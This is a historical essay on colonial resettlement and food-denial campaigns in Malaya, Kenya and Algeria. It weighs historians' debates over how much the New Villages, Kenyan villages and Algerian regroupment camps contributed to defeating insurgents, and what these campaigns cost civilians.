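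In Komer's account, a typical operation began with several weeks of secret planning. The police Special Branch, which handled intelligence, worked out where the insurgents were and who supplied them. The planners then chose an area small enough for the troops to seal but large enough to make the insurgents go hungry. Soldiers surrounded every village in it before dawn. Police confiscated food above the permitted amount, began strict rationing, and searched everyone who went out. In the larger operations from 1953, police also arrested known suppliers, which deprived the insurgents of contacts as well as food.

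Meanwhile, patrols waited on the paths between the jungle and the villages and destroyed any crops they found deeper in the jungle. Intelligence mattered more than numbers, and a British research team found that advance information was crucial to successful patrols and ambushes. Hungry insurgents were more likely to surrender, and some who surrendered told the police where to lay ambushes.

Officials told villagers that the restrictions would end once the insurgents had gone and villagers had shown they would inform on them. From September 1953 the government declared quiet districts "white" and relaxed the controls there. In Schelling's terms, this added coercion to brute force, because the promise of relaxed controls gave people a reason to help the government. The bargain was collective, so even a family that had never dealt with the insurgents had to wait for its neighbours to cooperate.

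### Operation Ginger

*Resettlement and Food Control in Malaya* (Sunderland, 1964) uses a case study to show how hunger and military pressure together affected the insurgents' will to fight. Komer cites the same work in describing Operation Ginger, which ran for 15 months in the state of Perak in 1958 and 1959.

The army used five infantry battalions, a squadron of the Special Air Service, a troop of armoured cars, two artillery batteries and an engineer battalion. Another 1,899 men came from the police, the Home Guard and other services. Komer gives the total as a little over 4,200 men, or about 20 for each insurgent. That leaves only about 2,300 soldiers for the army units, so some units were probably well below full strength or took part only some of the time.

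Little happened for the first three months. A food store lasting six to eight weeks, stretched by short rations, would account for much of that delay. Over the next twelve months the security forces killed, captured or accepted the surrender of 222 insurgents, an average of between 18 and 19 a month. Komer does not say how many were in each group.

If all 4,200 men served for the whole 15 months, removing each insurgent took about 24 man-years. The government could commit this many men in 1958 because few insurgents remained elsewhere. Using 20 men against every insurgent in 1951 would have taken about 150,000 men. The government then had about 40,000 soldiers and 67,000 police, plus part-time Home Guards, so it had to work through the country one district at a time. Ginger was unusually large and, in Komer's judgement, highly successful, so the average operation probably achieved much less.

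### What the insurgents did instead

The insurgents looked for other sources of food. Wild food in the deep jungle gave them an unbalanced diet, so they cleared gardens. Crops are easy to see from the air against the surrounding forest, and the Royal Air Force completed a photographic survey of Malaya early in 1953. Patrols destroyed the gardens they found, and aircraft sprayed a small number with herbicide. According to Komer, the insurgents could not farm any substantial area without being seen. Small plots hidden under the trees were harder to find but fed fewer people.

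The insurgents' other main substitute was the Orang Asli, the indigenous peoples of the forest. As the insurgents moved deeper into the jungle after 1951, they persuaded or forced these communities to grow food for them and warn them of patrols. At one time the government thought 12,000 to 15,000 Orang Asli were under insurgent influence. But the Orang Asli had little spare food, and insurgents who seized it made enemies.

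Earlier in the Emergency, officials had moved some Orang Asli into lowland camps, where many died of disease. Templer chose instead to control them by "taking protection and administration to them". From 1952 police built forts deep in the jungle and offered the surrounding communities protection and better living conditions. The government supplied many of the forts by air, while the insurgents had no way to supply their own camps by air. Monthly air deliveries to the security forces rose from about 13 tons in the first year of the Emergency to 324 tons in 1955.

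Some Orang Asli eventually fought for the government. Komer reports that a force of about 300 killed more insurgents in the last two years of the Emergency than all the other security forces together. Few insurgents were left by then, but the change was a serious loss for a movement that had depended on Orang Asli communities for food and warnings.

Smuggling from the villages remained the simplest substitute. People could hide some rice in a bicycle frame or the bottom of a latex bucket, and searchers had to deal with hundreds of people leaving for work at dawn. In 1956 the government set up a department to standardise food control. Two years later it had only 151 professional staff and about 200 clerks, and the police and army still did most of the searching. Because searches could not find all the rice, the government made smuggling less useful by shrinking the ration, cooking the rice,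 or ambushing whoever came to collect smuggled rice.

### Life behind the wire

Many families arrived to find little more than a plot of ground, and built plain huts inside the fence. According to official figures, resettlement and regrouping cost about 20 million US dollars over three years, or roughly 17 dollars for each person in the two programmes. Villagers lived under a curfew and queued to be searched on their way to work. The communists called the settlements concentration camps, and so did some residents. The historian Tan Teng Phee interviewed former residents and took the title of a 2009 article, "Like a Concentration Camp, lah", from one of them.

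Komer says that the authorities took great care not to offend people during searches, but he was writing for the American defence department about what had worked, and he reported little from the villagers. Food control could also be a punishment. In March 1952, after insurgents killed 12 men in an ambush near the town of Tanjong Malim, Templer confined its people to their homes for 22 hours a day and cut their rice ration. He was punishing them for not giving the police information, although many probably had none to give.

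Conditions improved, though slowly in some places. About 430 resettlement officers looked after the villages. Assistants, many of them young Chinese, lived among the residents and pressed for schools, clinics and piped water. Some of these villages got shared taps before nearby Malay villages had any. By 1955 more than half of the country's villages, including Malay ones, had elected councils, and about three-quarters of voters took part.

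For farmers, the most lasting loss was often land. A sixth of an acre could hold a house, some vegetables and a few pigs, but it could not replace a farm. The political scientist Francis Loh studied the New Villages of the Kinta Valley, a tin-mining district in Perak where many squatters had grown vegetables and other crops. He found that resettlement cut families off from their fields and left them more dependent on wages, and that they waited a long time for secure title to land.

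Komer writes that people came to prefer the New Villages, and that almost none went back when the government lifted the restrictions. Their staying is weaker evidence of contentment than it seems, because by then families had spent years building houses and finding work there, their children were at school there, and most had never had a legal right to the land they had left.

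## Malaya: how much resettlement contributed to the communist defeat

At the end of 1951 the government in Malaya seemed to be losing. Insurgents had killed the high commissioner in October, attacks were close to their highest level of the war, and Briggs went home in December with his plan unfinished. Within months attacks fell sharply, and by 1953 the party's Central Committee had retreated to the Thai border. Historians accept this sequence but disagree about how much resettlement contributed to the reversal.

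The historian Karl Hack treats resettlement as central to the communist defeat. In *Debating the Malayan Emergency* (April 2025), the political scientist Richard Stubbs calls this view the "new orthodoxy" and argues that it is much more debatable than its supporters admit. Hack and Stubbs disagree most sharply about why the Malayan Communist Party changed its strategy in October 1951.

### Hack's case

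Hack dates the turning point to between the summers of 1951 and 1952. Earlier historians often credited it to Templer, who arrived only in February 1952. Hack told Manea (2011), in *Setting the Record Straight on Malayan Counterinsurgency Strategy*, that population control ended the insurgency as a growing threat to the government's survival, but that the insurgency might have lingered as a serious nuisance without later improvements. He also thinks resettlement could work only after troops had broken up the large insurgent units of 1948 and 1949, because officials could not have run villages where insurgents came and went freely.

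In *The Emergency 1948–1960 Malayan Communist Party Strategies*, Hack explains that the party ordered scattered food stores in November 1949 to support a force of over 100 fighters in each state, and later larger forces with permanent bases. Insurgents could smuggle some rice out of a resettled village, but Hack argues that it was not enough for an army that was meant to grow. In August 1950 the party issued a guide to resisting resettlement, and insurgents killed people who cooperated with the government. Attacks peaked in 1951, but the government kept resettling people.

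The party's new orders, known as the October 1951 Resolutions, accepted that it could neither destroy the settlements nor set up bases soon. Hack's summary includes these instructions:

- Ask less of resettled people, and avoid sabotage that damaged their livelihoods.
- Transfer some fighters from the army to work more closely with the Min Yuen.
- Attack mostly in groups of a dozen or fewer, and mainly against military targets.
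- Grow food in the jungle, move commanders deeper into it, and rely more on the Orang Asli.
- Seek allies in the towns and trade unions, and stop automatically attacking junior officials of the Malayan Chinese Association, the main anti-communist Chinese party.

Hack set out much of his evidence for what caused this change in *Correspondence* (2000), an exchange with the historian Anthony Short. The Resolutions linked past and future resettlement to supply problems. Chin Peng, the party's secretary-general, told historians in Canberra in 1999 that supplies had become harder to get and that the campaign against resettlement had failed. In his memoirs he wrote that the party had faced "nothing less than a crisis of survival".

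Hack also relies on official reports. In June 1951 Gurney and Briggs told London that more people were giving information, more insurgents were surrendering, and the Emergency was approaching a turning point. According to Hack, by the time Briggs left, troops were making contact with insurgents more often and killing more of them relative to their own losses. British intelligence officers thought resettlement was the main reason for the party's change of policy.

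Major incidents then halved in about six months of 1952. Because the party had ordered its units to attack less, the fall shows that they obeyed, but not why the party gave the order. The fall was steepest from about March to May, soon after Templer arrived, so the timing alone cannot rule out his influence. But his police retraining and village services had barely begun, and orders from the Central Committee took weeks to reach fighters in the jungle, so the Resolutions better explain such an early fall.

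### The settlements in 1951

Resettlement had moved most of the squatters by the end of 1951, but Stubbs doubts that it controlled them. He draws on Short, who became the government's official historian of the Emergency in 1960 and had access to its secret Malayan files. Short found that very few settlements were complete in 1951. Many lacked barbed wire and lights, and he thought the insurgents' only difficulty was that they might have to walk further for supplies. Even at the end of 1952, only 17 of the 180 New Villages that needed perimeter lighting had it.

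The guards were also poorly prepared. The commissioner of police said his men's lack of leadership, supervision and training was dangerous. Many Home Guards carried batons because there were not enough shotguns. Tan Cheng Lock, the president of the Malayan Chinese Association, called the use of unarmed guards "a half-hearted policy and a farce".

Living conditions were also bad. John Humphrey, who studied resettlement in the 1960s and collected questionnaires from more than 2,000 villagers, found constant flooding, too few taps and too little farmland. By late 1951 some settlements were close to shutting down because they were unsafe and unfit to live in. In November of that year, Briggs warned that people's morale might fall "below the danger point" before his plan took effect.

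This is strong evidence that the government had not sealed off the insurgents. The insurgents needed only a tiny share of the squatters' rice, and untrained guards at an unfinished fence could hardly have stopped all of it. Hack's own finding that area clearance was "going nowhere" is consistent with this.

But a settlement could disrupt the insurgents' supplies even before it was secure. When a family was moved away from the jungle edge, the insurgents lost the crops it had grown there, and Stubbs accepts that resettled people produced less food. To get supplies, the insurgents then had to approach a settlement near a road or a police post, where they were more likely to meet a patrol. Despite these losses, the party could have enough food for its existing bands but too little to build up the stores it needed for larger ones.

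Hack does not appear to have replied to Stubbs in print, but he answered a similar criticism from Short in *Correspondence*. Short had asked whether the settlements of 1951 were secure and had stopped supplying the insurgents. Hack replied that the best test of resettlement was how the insurgents and the Chinese population reacted, rather than whether officials had finished the work. This is a reasonable test, but the party's reaction supports Hack only if resettlement caused it.

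### What surrendered insurgents said about hunger

Nearly 250 insurgents surrendered in 1950 and 1951. Stubbs reports that more than half of them said they disliked the party's policies, and over 40 percent mentioned internal friction or a sense of hopelessness. None gave a food shortage as the reason. Stubbs finds that hunger became a problem only in 1952, and argues that the insurgents could get food from towns that resettlement had not touched. Food was available in Tras, for example, where a government raid on shops in November 1951 found about 50,000 dollars' worth of stored rice.

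The surrenders suggest that few insurgents were starving in 1951. But they are a poor test of resettlement because many happened too early. Most squatters had not yet moved at the end of 1950, and nationwide food controls began only in June 1951. The sample is also small, equal to about one in 30 of the party's fighters at their peak. Some insurgents may have felt hopeless partly because they saw the villages filling up, but the categories are too broad to tell.

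The same dates are a problem for Hack's argument. Chin Peng said the leaders reviewed their strategy in August and September 1951, when the nationwide food controls were only two or three months old, so they cannot have been responding to a long period of hunger under those controls. They more likely feared what resettlement would do to their plans for expansion, and Hack does say that they wanted to forestall worse shortages. On this reading, resettlement affected the party's strategy before it left many fighters hungry.

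### The party's own violence

The rival explanation is that the party changed course because it had alienated rural Chinese. Stubbs cites Marc Opper's study of party documents, which traces the problem to 1949, when leaders came to believe that violence could make people support them. Insurgents slashed rubber trees, which deprived tappers of their wages whatever they thought of British rule. They also burned buses, took people's identity cards, killed villagers and, in rare cases, burned whole villages.

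Lucian Pye interviewed 60 surrendered insurgents in 1952 and 1953 and found that Min Yuen leaders had complained that the fighters' indiscriminate attacks were making even routine work difficult. Other specialists on the party, including C. C. Chin and Cheah Boon Keng, also attribute the Resolutions to the harm the party's violence had done. Chin Peng's memoirs support this view. He called it a "bitter pill to swallow" to discover that the party's military approach had been "utterly inappropriate".

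The content of the Resolutions fits both explanations. Worry about food could explain the plans to clear jungle gardens and depend on the Orang Asli, and perhaps the reduced demands on villagers, but the decision to spare junior officials of a rival party suggests that the party was also worried about villagers' anger. Hack's book treats the Resolutions as a radical response to the pressure of the Briggs Plan. His later *The Emergency 1948–1960 Malayan Communist Party Strategies* is more cautious and more convincing. It describes the military and political causes as closely connected, and says that the leaders' main concern was to strengthen the civilian organisation that supported the whole struggle.

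Some of the violence was a reaction to population control. Insurgents destroyed identity cards because registration threatened them, and they killed people who helped with resettlement. So the Briggs Plan probably worsened the party's relations with villagers by provoking attacks on them. But the party had adopted its harsher approach before Briggs arrived, so the plan did not create the problem.

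### Whom to believe

Chin Peng's account is not fully reliable. He admitted in Canberra that he could not remember everything, and Stubbs finds that he confused his dates. His memoirs describe floodlights and police guards around the settlements of 1951, when most settlements that needed lights had none. He also had a motive to exaggerate resettlement's role in the defeat, because losing to an ingenious British plan was less embarrassing than losing through his own mistakes. He had become leader at 23, after the party discovered that his predecessor, Lai Tek, had worked for French, British and Japanese intelligence, and some members distrusted Chin Peng as Lai Tek's protégé.

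But Stubbs takes this too far. Chin Peng did admit that the party's military approach had been wrong, which did not flatter him. The case for resettlement also does not depend on his memory, because the Resolutions themselves discuss supplies. A party document from June 1951 is stronger evidence against Hack, because it declared the Briggs Plan a failure. The leaders may have written it to keep up morale, or changed their minds over the summer.

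The senior British officials were poor witnesses for a different reason. They wanted to reassure London that the campaign was making progress, and their optimism in June 1951 looked misplaced by November. They also knew little about the party's inner workings. The head of British security intelligence in the region reported that, as far as he knew, nobody had penetrated the party at a high level. But once intelligence officers had a copy of the Resolutions, they could read them without a source inside the party, so their interpretation deserves some weight, though less than the text.

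The critics mostly used local files, interviews and fieldwork, which are better evidence of whether a village had a fence, but these sources have their own biases. Tan Teng Phee interviewed villagers in 2007 and 2008, even longer after the events than when Chin Peng gave his account in Canberra. Pye's informants had all abandoned the party, so they were likely to dislike its methods. C. C. Too, another of the specialists whom Stubbs cites, worked in the government's information service and had reason to present the Resolutions as an admission of terrorism. Stubbs also has a stake in the argument, since his 1989 book was among the earlier histories that Hack's work challenged.

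### Other causes of the defeat

The Korean War began in June 1950, the same month as large-scale resettlement. Rubber prices quadrupled and tin prices doubled. Stubbs explains that these higher prices doubled the government's revenue and gave estates and mines enough profit to regroup their workers. Officials had expected to resettle fewer than 300,000 people, and without the extra money they could hardly have moved half a million so quickly. The boom also brought nearly full employment and higher wages, which must have helped some farmers who had lost their land. The boom ended in 1952, but by then most of the squatters had moved.

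The boom therefore contributed partly through resettlement, so it is odd to treat the two as competing explanations. Many of Templer's reforms also worked partly through resettlement. Unlike Gurney and Briggs, he controlled both the civil government and military operations. He retrained the police, gave Special Branch more independence and its own training school, and spread methods that had worked in one district to others. Villages gained clinics and community halls faster than before. Humphrey thought the results were "startling" once officials shifted their attention from the number of people resettled to the quality of their lives.

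Hack accepts that Templer made the campaign much more efficient, but doubts that Britain needed Templer in particular. In *Correspondence* he notes that Gurney, the day before he died, already expected the emphasis to shift soon from quantity to quality. Hack was replying to Short, whose letter described a crisis of confidence in late 1951 that made the choice of the next leader important. Nobody can know how Gurney would have done had he lived. The contribution of Templer's administration is easier to see in Pahang, where communist committees had recovered after Briggs's short operations ended and the troops left. Longer operations between 1953 and 1955 cleared the committees from most of the state.

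The party had serious weaknesses before anyone built a New Village. In June 1948 it had no more than a dozen or two armed men ready in each state, and for the first few months its state committees fought almost independently. Its attempts to concentrate larger forces in Kelantan and Pahang failed in 1949, one because of hunger and the other because the British sent in many troops. Humphrey, whom Stubbs cites, concluded that the party contributed more to its own defeat than the British did. He has a point about the party's incompetence, but it carried out more attacks in 1951 than in 1949.

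Ethnic division limited how far the insurgency could grow. According to *The Emergency 1948–1960 Malayan Communist Party Strategies*, more than 90 percent of insurgents and their supporters were Chinese. Memories of violence between Malays and Chinese in 1945 and 1946 made it harder for the party to recruit Malays, although it did form a Malay regiment in 1949. The police recruited heavily among Malays. The division also made resettlement easier to target, since most of the insurgents' helpers came from one minority and many lived in squatter settlements. Help from abroad might have offset some of these disadvantages, but the insurgents received none.

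Independence came too late to explain what happened in 1951, but it mattered more towards the end. Malaya elected its first federal government in 1955. Chin Peng tried to negotiate that December, but the elected leaders refused to recognise his party. Independence in August 1957 then took away one of the party's main reasons for fighting. Surrenders, which had accounted for about a fifth of the insurgents' annual losses, rose rapidly from 1957. Food denial operations were also putting heavy pressure on the remaining insurgents, so the rise was not due to independence alone.

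### Was resettlement necessary, and was it enough?

The evidence indicates that population control was not sufficient to defeat the insurgents, although some historians who cite Hack have concluded that it was. The government had moved most of the squatters by the end of 1951, yet thousands of insurgents were still in the field and committees kept recovering after operations. Ending the Emergency took more than eight further years, with a better police force and much longer operations. Hack himself compares counterinsurgency to making tea, in which no single step is enough.

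It is harder to say whether resettlement was necessary. Stubbs accepts that the Briggs Plan was important and suggests treating it as one of several necessary conditions, along with the boom, Templer's reforms, a weak enemy, strong political parties and independence. This avoids giving one man or policy all the credit, but the claim that all of these conditions were necessary is also bold. It is hard to test, because there was no comparable district where the government left the squatters alone and did everything else.

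The government could not have won the way it did without resettlement. Food denial depended on housing people where police could ration their food, search them and watch who went out. Soldiers could not have done this across thousands of scattered farms. It is unknown whether another method would have beaten a party so weak and isolated. The party's failures in 1949 suggest that troops could stop it from holding territory without resettlement, but the surge in attacks that followed suggests they could not suppress it for long.

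The remaining claim, that resettlement worked only once services and guards were in place, is partly right. Resettlement had some effect before these improvements, because unfinished settlements helped persuade the party to give up its plan for bases. But it worked poorly as a way to keep food from insurgents until the government had enough trained people to run it. Hunger became a problem for the insurgents in 1952, and the Home Guard became effective only after Briggs had left.

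The case that services contributed to the defeat is weaker, because they arrived at about the same time as better policing and the effects of the two are hard to separate. Under Templer, a village might get a community hall but also, during an operation, a longer curfew and a smaller rice ration. Clinics and water taps probably made people more willing to cooperate, but most villagers had seen few of them when the Communist Party changed course in October 1951.

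## Kenya and Algeria: mass resettlement, the Nairobi round-up and the fortified border

In October 1952, while Britain was still moving people into Malaya's New Villages, it declared another emergency in Kenya, against Mau Mau, an armed movement among the Kikuyu, who made up about a fifth of the colony's African population. Lonsdale (1990), in *Mau Maus of the Mind*, considers Mau Mau less of a threat than the Malayan communists, though the British thought it more atrocious. In 1954 France faced a much larger revolt in Algeria. Britain and France each moved at least a million people and broke most of the armed bands inside the colony, but both had left by the end of 1963.

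### What the forest fighters depended on

Most Mau Mau fighters lived in the forests of the Aberdare mountains and Mount Kenya. These forests bordered the Kikuyu reserves, the districts the colonial government had set aside for Kikuyu farmers. Homesteads were scattered along the ridges, so women and girls could carry food to the forest edge at night without passing a police post.

Nairobi supplied Mau Mau with money, recruits, medicine and stolen ammunition. *Kenya, 1950s* (Far Outliers, 2008) reproduces a passage in which the journalist Martin Meredith explains that the city's African population doubled after the Second World War. More than half were Kikuyu, including many former soldiers who had come home to poverty and pass laws. Mau Mau's organisers could easily hide among them.

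The Mau Mau fighters had no foreign backer, and many carried home-made guns. Elstein (2010), in *Daniel Goldhagen and Kenya*, estimates that there were no more than 20,000 armed fighters and that as many of their fellow Kikuyu joined the Home Guard and the prison service. Nearly all of the 1,800 civilians that Mau Mau is known to have killed were Kikuyu. At Lari, insurgents murdered 74 people, and the local Home Guard then hunted down and killed 150 men it blamed for the attack. The British therefore had guards and informers who knew the villagers personally, which they had badly lacked in Malaya in 1951.

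### Operation Anvil

On 24 April 1954 General Sir George Erskine's troops and police sealed off Nairobi and began to search it district by district. They held Kikuyu and the related Embu and Meru for screening, in which hooded informers picked out suspects, and released most other Africans. Within about two weeks they had sent some 20,000 suspects to a camp at Langata and expelled another 30,000 people to the reserves.

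Whether a person faced an informer therefore depended on his ethnic group. The operation cut off the forest bands' money, ammunition and recruits from the city all at once, and they had no other city to turn to. But Erskine had also sent 30,000 people, many with a new grievance, to districts next to the forests.

### Villages and the ditch

From June 1954 the government forced the remaining rural Kikuyu into guarded villages. By late 1955 about a million people lived in some 800 of them. Families had to pull down their homes, build new huts around a Home Guard post and live under a curfew. The authorities in Malaya had taken two and a half years to resettle fewer than half as many people, and had paid them compensation.

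Elstein argues that the villages protected loyal Kikuyu as well as keeping supplies from fighters in the forest, though he accepts that villagers suffered from limits on farming and from violent attacks. The Home Guard posts in the villages did not protect families that sympathised with Mau Mau.

The government also made villagers dig a ditch about 50 miles long beside the Mount Kenya forest, and lined it with barbed wire and sharpened bamboo. Troops were allowed to shoot anyone they found in the forest beyond it. A lone fighter could probably cross the ditch at night, but it seriously hindered a woman carrying a sack of maize or a band driving stolen cattle.

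### Detention and the defeat in the forests

Detention removed suppliers and potential recruits directly. Officially, 80,000 people passed through the camps during the Emergency. The historian David Anderson estimates 150,000, and Caroline Elkins of Harvard between 160,000 and 320,000. Even by the official count, the camps held 70,000 people in December 1954, at least three times the number of armed fighters there had ever been. Typhoid, dysentery and poor diet killed hundreds of detainees.

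Elstein's account of the camps is too mild. He says the only documented case of multiple violent deaths there came in 1959, when guards at Hola beat eleven prisoners to death for refusing to work. He was writing before Britain admitted, in 2011, that it had kept thousands of colonial files out of the public archives. In 2013 the British government accepted that detainees had suffered torture, and agreed to pay about £20 million to settle claims by more than 5,000 Kenyans.

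The army spent most of 1954 securing the reserves and left much of the forest war to bombers. In January 1955 it turned to the forests. British estimates of the number of fighters there fell from over 10,000 in 1953 to about 2,000 by the end of 1955. Only a few hundred remained by October 1956, when the police captured the field commander Dedan Kimathi with the help of former insurgents.

The order of events suggests that separation mattered, because the insurgency collapsed after losing access to both Nairobi and the reserves. It does not show how much the villages contributed, because they filled up while the government was detaining tens of thousands of likely helpers, and the army began its forest sweeps before the villages were finished.

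### How many Kikuyu died

In *Imperial Reckoning* (2005), Elkins argued that as many as 300,000 Kikuyu were unaccounted for at the end of the Emergency. She compared the 1948 and 1962 censuses, counting the Embu and Meru as Kikuyu, and found that their combined population had grown by 42 percent, while that of the Kamba, Luo and Luhya had grown by 61 percent. For a starting population of roughly 1.6 million, that gap of 19 percentage points comes to about 300,000 people.

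Elstein, a television executive who had been disputing the book in print since 2005, points out that the Kikuyu population alone grew by 60 percent. The slow growth was among the Embu and Meru. Elkins had some reason to group them with the Kikuyu, since both peoples also took part in the revolt. But when applied to the Kikuyu alone, her method shows almost nobody missing, even though they bore most of the repression, so it is a poor way to count the dead.

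The demographer Blacker (2007) re-examined the death toll in *The demography of Mau Mau*. He had advised Kenya's government on its censuses, so he knew the data well but was not a complete outsider. Elstein reports that Blacker found about 50,000 deaths above the normal rate: 26,000 children under ten, 7,000 women and 17,000 men. Blacker argued that if 300,000 people had died, perhaps half of all adult men would have been missing, but later censuses show no such gap in the age groups. This argument assumes that most of the dead were men, so it would not rule out a very large toll among small children, but Blacker also estimated child deaths.

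His total could be too low or too high by some thousands, depending on the death rate taken as normal, but it is much better founded than the figure of 300,000. It is still a terrible figure for a resettlement programme, though Elstein presents it as a vindication of British policy, at least against the charge of genocide. Blacker attributed the deaths of the women and children to food shortages, poorly nourished mothers and infections that spread more easily in the villages. Those 33,000 deaths average about 40 per village and are nearly three times the 11,503 Mau Mau the government said it had killed in action.

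### Forbidden zones and camps in Algeria

The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt against French rule on 1 November 1954. Its army, the ALN, operated in companies of about 120 men. The companies usually camped where several valleys met, close to a village that could supply them, according to Chemins de mémoire's *1958 A new Republic at war*, a French official history.

The army responded by declaring forbidden zones and driving out the people who lived there. The sociologists Bourdieu and Sayad (2006), in *A dominação colonial e o sabir cultural*, quote an official directive that aimed to empty areas the army did not control and remove the population from rebel influence. The army regarded anyone who stayed as a rebel, as Weyler had in Cuba. Soldiers on the Collo peninsula in the north-east burned forests, destroyed food stores and smashed roof tiles so that nobody could move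 back.

At first this was closer to depopulation than to forced relocation, because officers gave little thought to where people would go. From 1957 the army systematically put them into *camps de regroupement* (regroupment camps) beside its posts. In the Ouarsenis mountains, according to Marcel Lesne, who ran social centres in Algeria, the army moved 33,000 of the 46,000 inhabitants, and 35 of the 41 camps had no prospect of supporting the people in them (De Montlibert, 2026, *Les camps de regroupement en Algérie 1954-1962*). Lesne blamed officers for ignoring the most important rule, to keep farmers within reach of their fields and pastures.

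Emptying land did not always deny it to the insurgents. According to an official document of November 1959 on the Collo region, cited by Bourdieu and Sayad, the insurgents had practically complete control of the forbidden zones. Since 1958 the army had had too few men to enter these zones more than occasionally. About 8 percent of the population had stayed behind, growing food on small plots and hiding when troops came. In Malaya, patrols had tracked down similar plots in the jungle.

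### Rocard's report

In February 1959 Michel Rocard, a young finance inspector who later became prime minister, sent a confidential report on the camps to Paul Delouvrier, the new head of the civil government in Algeria. In the report, published in 2003 as *Rapport sur les camps de regroupement*, he described families who had lost their fields and animals and lived on irregular handouts of grain. In one of the worst camps, a doctor found people so weak that medicines no longer worked on them. Rocard also passed on a rule of thumb that once a camp reached a thousand people, about one child died there every two days.

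At that rate a camp would lose 18 percent of its people in a year. Among a million people, more than 180,000 children would die each year, so the rule could only have held in the worst camps or the worst months. De Montlibert cites Jacques Bugnicourt, an officer who worked in Algerian affairs, who estimated that 75,000 to 80,000 children died in the camps between 1957 and 1962. An encyclopedia entry, *Regroupement camps in the Algerian War*, puts total deaths at almost 200,000, a third of them infants under one. The two figures are compatible, but both are estimates rather than counts.

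French newspapers obtained the report and caused a scandal. Delouvrier launched the "Thousand Villages" programme to replace the worst camps, though Jadaliyya's *Photographing Confinement* argues that the new villages were still places of confinement. Control of the camps passed from the army to Delouvrier. According to tipaza.typepad.fr's *Les déracinés de Cherchell* (2023), he believed that France could not win without the population's support.

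Early in 1959 the government also banned the army from moving anyone without civilian permission, but the number of displaced people kept rising. In May 1959 the priest Rodhain (1959), in *Un million de réfugiés en Algérie*, reported an official figure of 600,000 displaced people, though his title gave a million. For 1960 Bourdieu and Sayad give 2,157,000 people in the camps, a quarter of the native population. Better counting may explain part of the increase, but the ban probably had little effect. For 1961 the historian Michel Cornaton counted 2,350,000 people in the camps and another 1,175,000 driven from their homes by the fighting (figures reproduced in Jadaliyya).

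### What the camps did to rural society

Bourdieu and Sayad studied camps in Collo, the Chélif valley and Kabylia during the war. People had reason to be careful about what they told strangers near an army post, but much of their evidence is counts of households and jobs, which fear would distort less.

*Paysans déracinés* (Bourdieu and Sayad, 1964) shows that many Algerians escaped resettlement. Of 193 households in a group called the Merdja, only 110 were still together in the camp at Djebabra. In 1957, more than 300 of the 500 people in one Collo hamlet fled to the port of Philippeville just before the army came for them. Those who could leave tended to be healthy men, or families with relatives in town. The people left in the camps were the old, the sick, the poor, and women whose husbands were dead or in prison. Resettlement was a poor way to keep recruits from the insurgents, because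 the most likely recruits were the people most able to escape.

Farming suffered even where land remained open. The Merdja's fields lay inside the forbidden zone. They could have worked as sharecroppers or labourers for their neighbours, the Djebabra, who could still reach their own fields, but they refused because this would have meant accepting the move. In the camps, mountain farmers lived beside men who earned wages in town, and many came to see their own work as hardly work at all. One butcher said he would not return to his hamlet even after peace came. Bourdieu and Sayad thought the camps sped up a decline of peasant life that land seizures and migration to France had already begun.

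The army did gain some control over people's incomes. With the fields gone, the local administration and the mayor were almost the only source of steady jobs in the camps, and they gave those jobs to people who cooperated. In the camp at Kerkera, the mayor had a share in 26 businesses and turned away anyone who would not take him as a partner. This won the loyalty of a few families. Among everyone else, kinship and the authority of elders gave way to a solidarity based on shared misery, which is unlikely to have helped France much.

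### The Morice Line

Tunisia and Morocco became independent in 1956 and let the ALN train and equip fighters on their soil, so France fortified Algeria's borders with both countries. Work on the barrier along the Tunisian border began in June 1957 and finished at the end of the year. It was named after the defence minister, André Morice, and ran for about 450 kilometres.

Médard, in *The military aspects of the Algerian War*, describes two parallel fences, one on each side of a railway. Weapons and Warfare's *The Battle on the Frontiers* adds that the main fence stood eight feet high, carried 5,000 volts and ran through a minefield overlooked by watchtowers. Insurgents could cut the wire, but this set off an alarm that showed where they were. Artillery already aimed at that stretch opened fire, and mobile troops drove to the breach along a purpose-built road. The columns behind Kitchener's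 blockhouses had no electronic alarm to show them where to go.

Chemins de mémoire reports that the number of weapons crossing from Tunisia fell from about 1,000 a month in May 1957 to 100 a month by early 1958. Médard finds that in 1957 the ALN lost more weapons than it captured and imported.

In January 1958 the FLN, afraid that its forces inside Algeria would dwindle, began to send large units across the border. By Médard's figures, the ALN lost 4,000 men and 4,500 weapons in four months of fighting, while the French had 1,000 dead. Other counts are lower for both sides. In the largest battle, which began near Souk-Ahras on 28 April, more than 1,000 insurgents fought French paratroopers for six days. This was the last big attempt to cross, and thousands of trained soldiers then remained in Tunisia, unable to join the war.

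Jadaliyya notes that the barrier made the camps grow rapidly, because the army cleared people from the land around it. The barrier also left the bases on the far side intact. On 8 February 1958 French aircraft bombed the Tunisian village of Sakiet Sidi Youssef, hitting a market and a school and killing about 70 people. Tunisia took the case to the United Nations, and France had to accept mediation by Britain and the United States.

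### How much the camps weakened the ALN

In February 1959 General Maurice Challe, the new French commander, began sweeping Algeria from west to east with concentrated reserves. According to Médard, his troops killed 33,800 insurgents and captured 14,100 in just over a year, which left about 22,000 inside the country.

If those numbers are right, it is hard to argue that the camps had cut off the ALN's recruits. Médard puts its strength in 1958 at about 46,000. For 22,000 to remain after losses of nearly 48,000, the insurgents must have found some 24,000 new fighters in little more than a year, with perhaps two million people in camps and the border almost shut. Alternatively, the army may have inflated its count of ALN losses, perhaps by including civilians whom soldiers shot in the forbidden zones. In that case French violence was less selective than it looked, and the ALN was less badly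 hurt.

The evidence that the fence weakened the insurgents is stronger than the evidence that the camps did, because the flow of weapons from Tunisia fell soon after the fence was built. But the insurgents were also under pressure from the navy, which was intercepting arms at sea, and from the French force in Algeria, which had some 460,000 troops by August 1956. French intelligence also tricked ALN commanders into believing that spies had infiltrated their units, and the commanders killed between 7,000 and 15,000 of their own members in the purges that followed. The camps presumably made it harder for insurgents to find food and shelter in districts that troops could patrol, but they achieved little in places that troops could not, such as Collo.

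### Why both colonial powers left

Britain left Kenya about seven years after it had broken Mau Mau, so the insurgents did not drive it out. The revolt had shown that the white settlers could not hold the colony without British troops, and the deaths at Hola caused a scandal in London that, Elstein says, almost brought down the government. By then Britain was also giving up colonies that had seen no revolt. In 1960 it accepted the principle of African majority rule in Kenya, and Jomo Kenyatta won the election of May 1963. He included three former Mau Mau members in his cabinet but called the movement a "disease". Defeating the forest fighters gave Britain several more years in Kenya and some influence over who would succeed it.

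France got much less for its effort, because the FLN's leadership was out of reach. The movement proclaimed a provisional government in September 1958, and by 1960 most of its remaining soldiers, around 30,000, were in Tunisia and Morocco, where they did not need food from Algerian villages. Médard says they were waiting for a diplomatic victory. The French public was also tired of a war that took conscripts and cost 54 billion francs.

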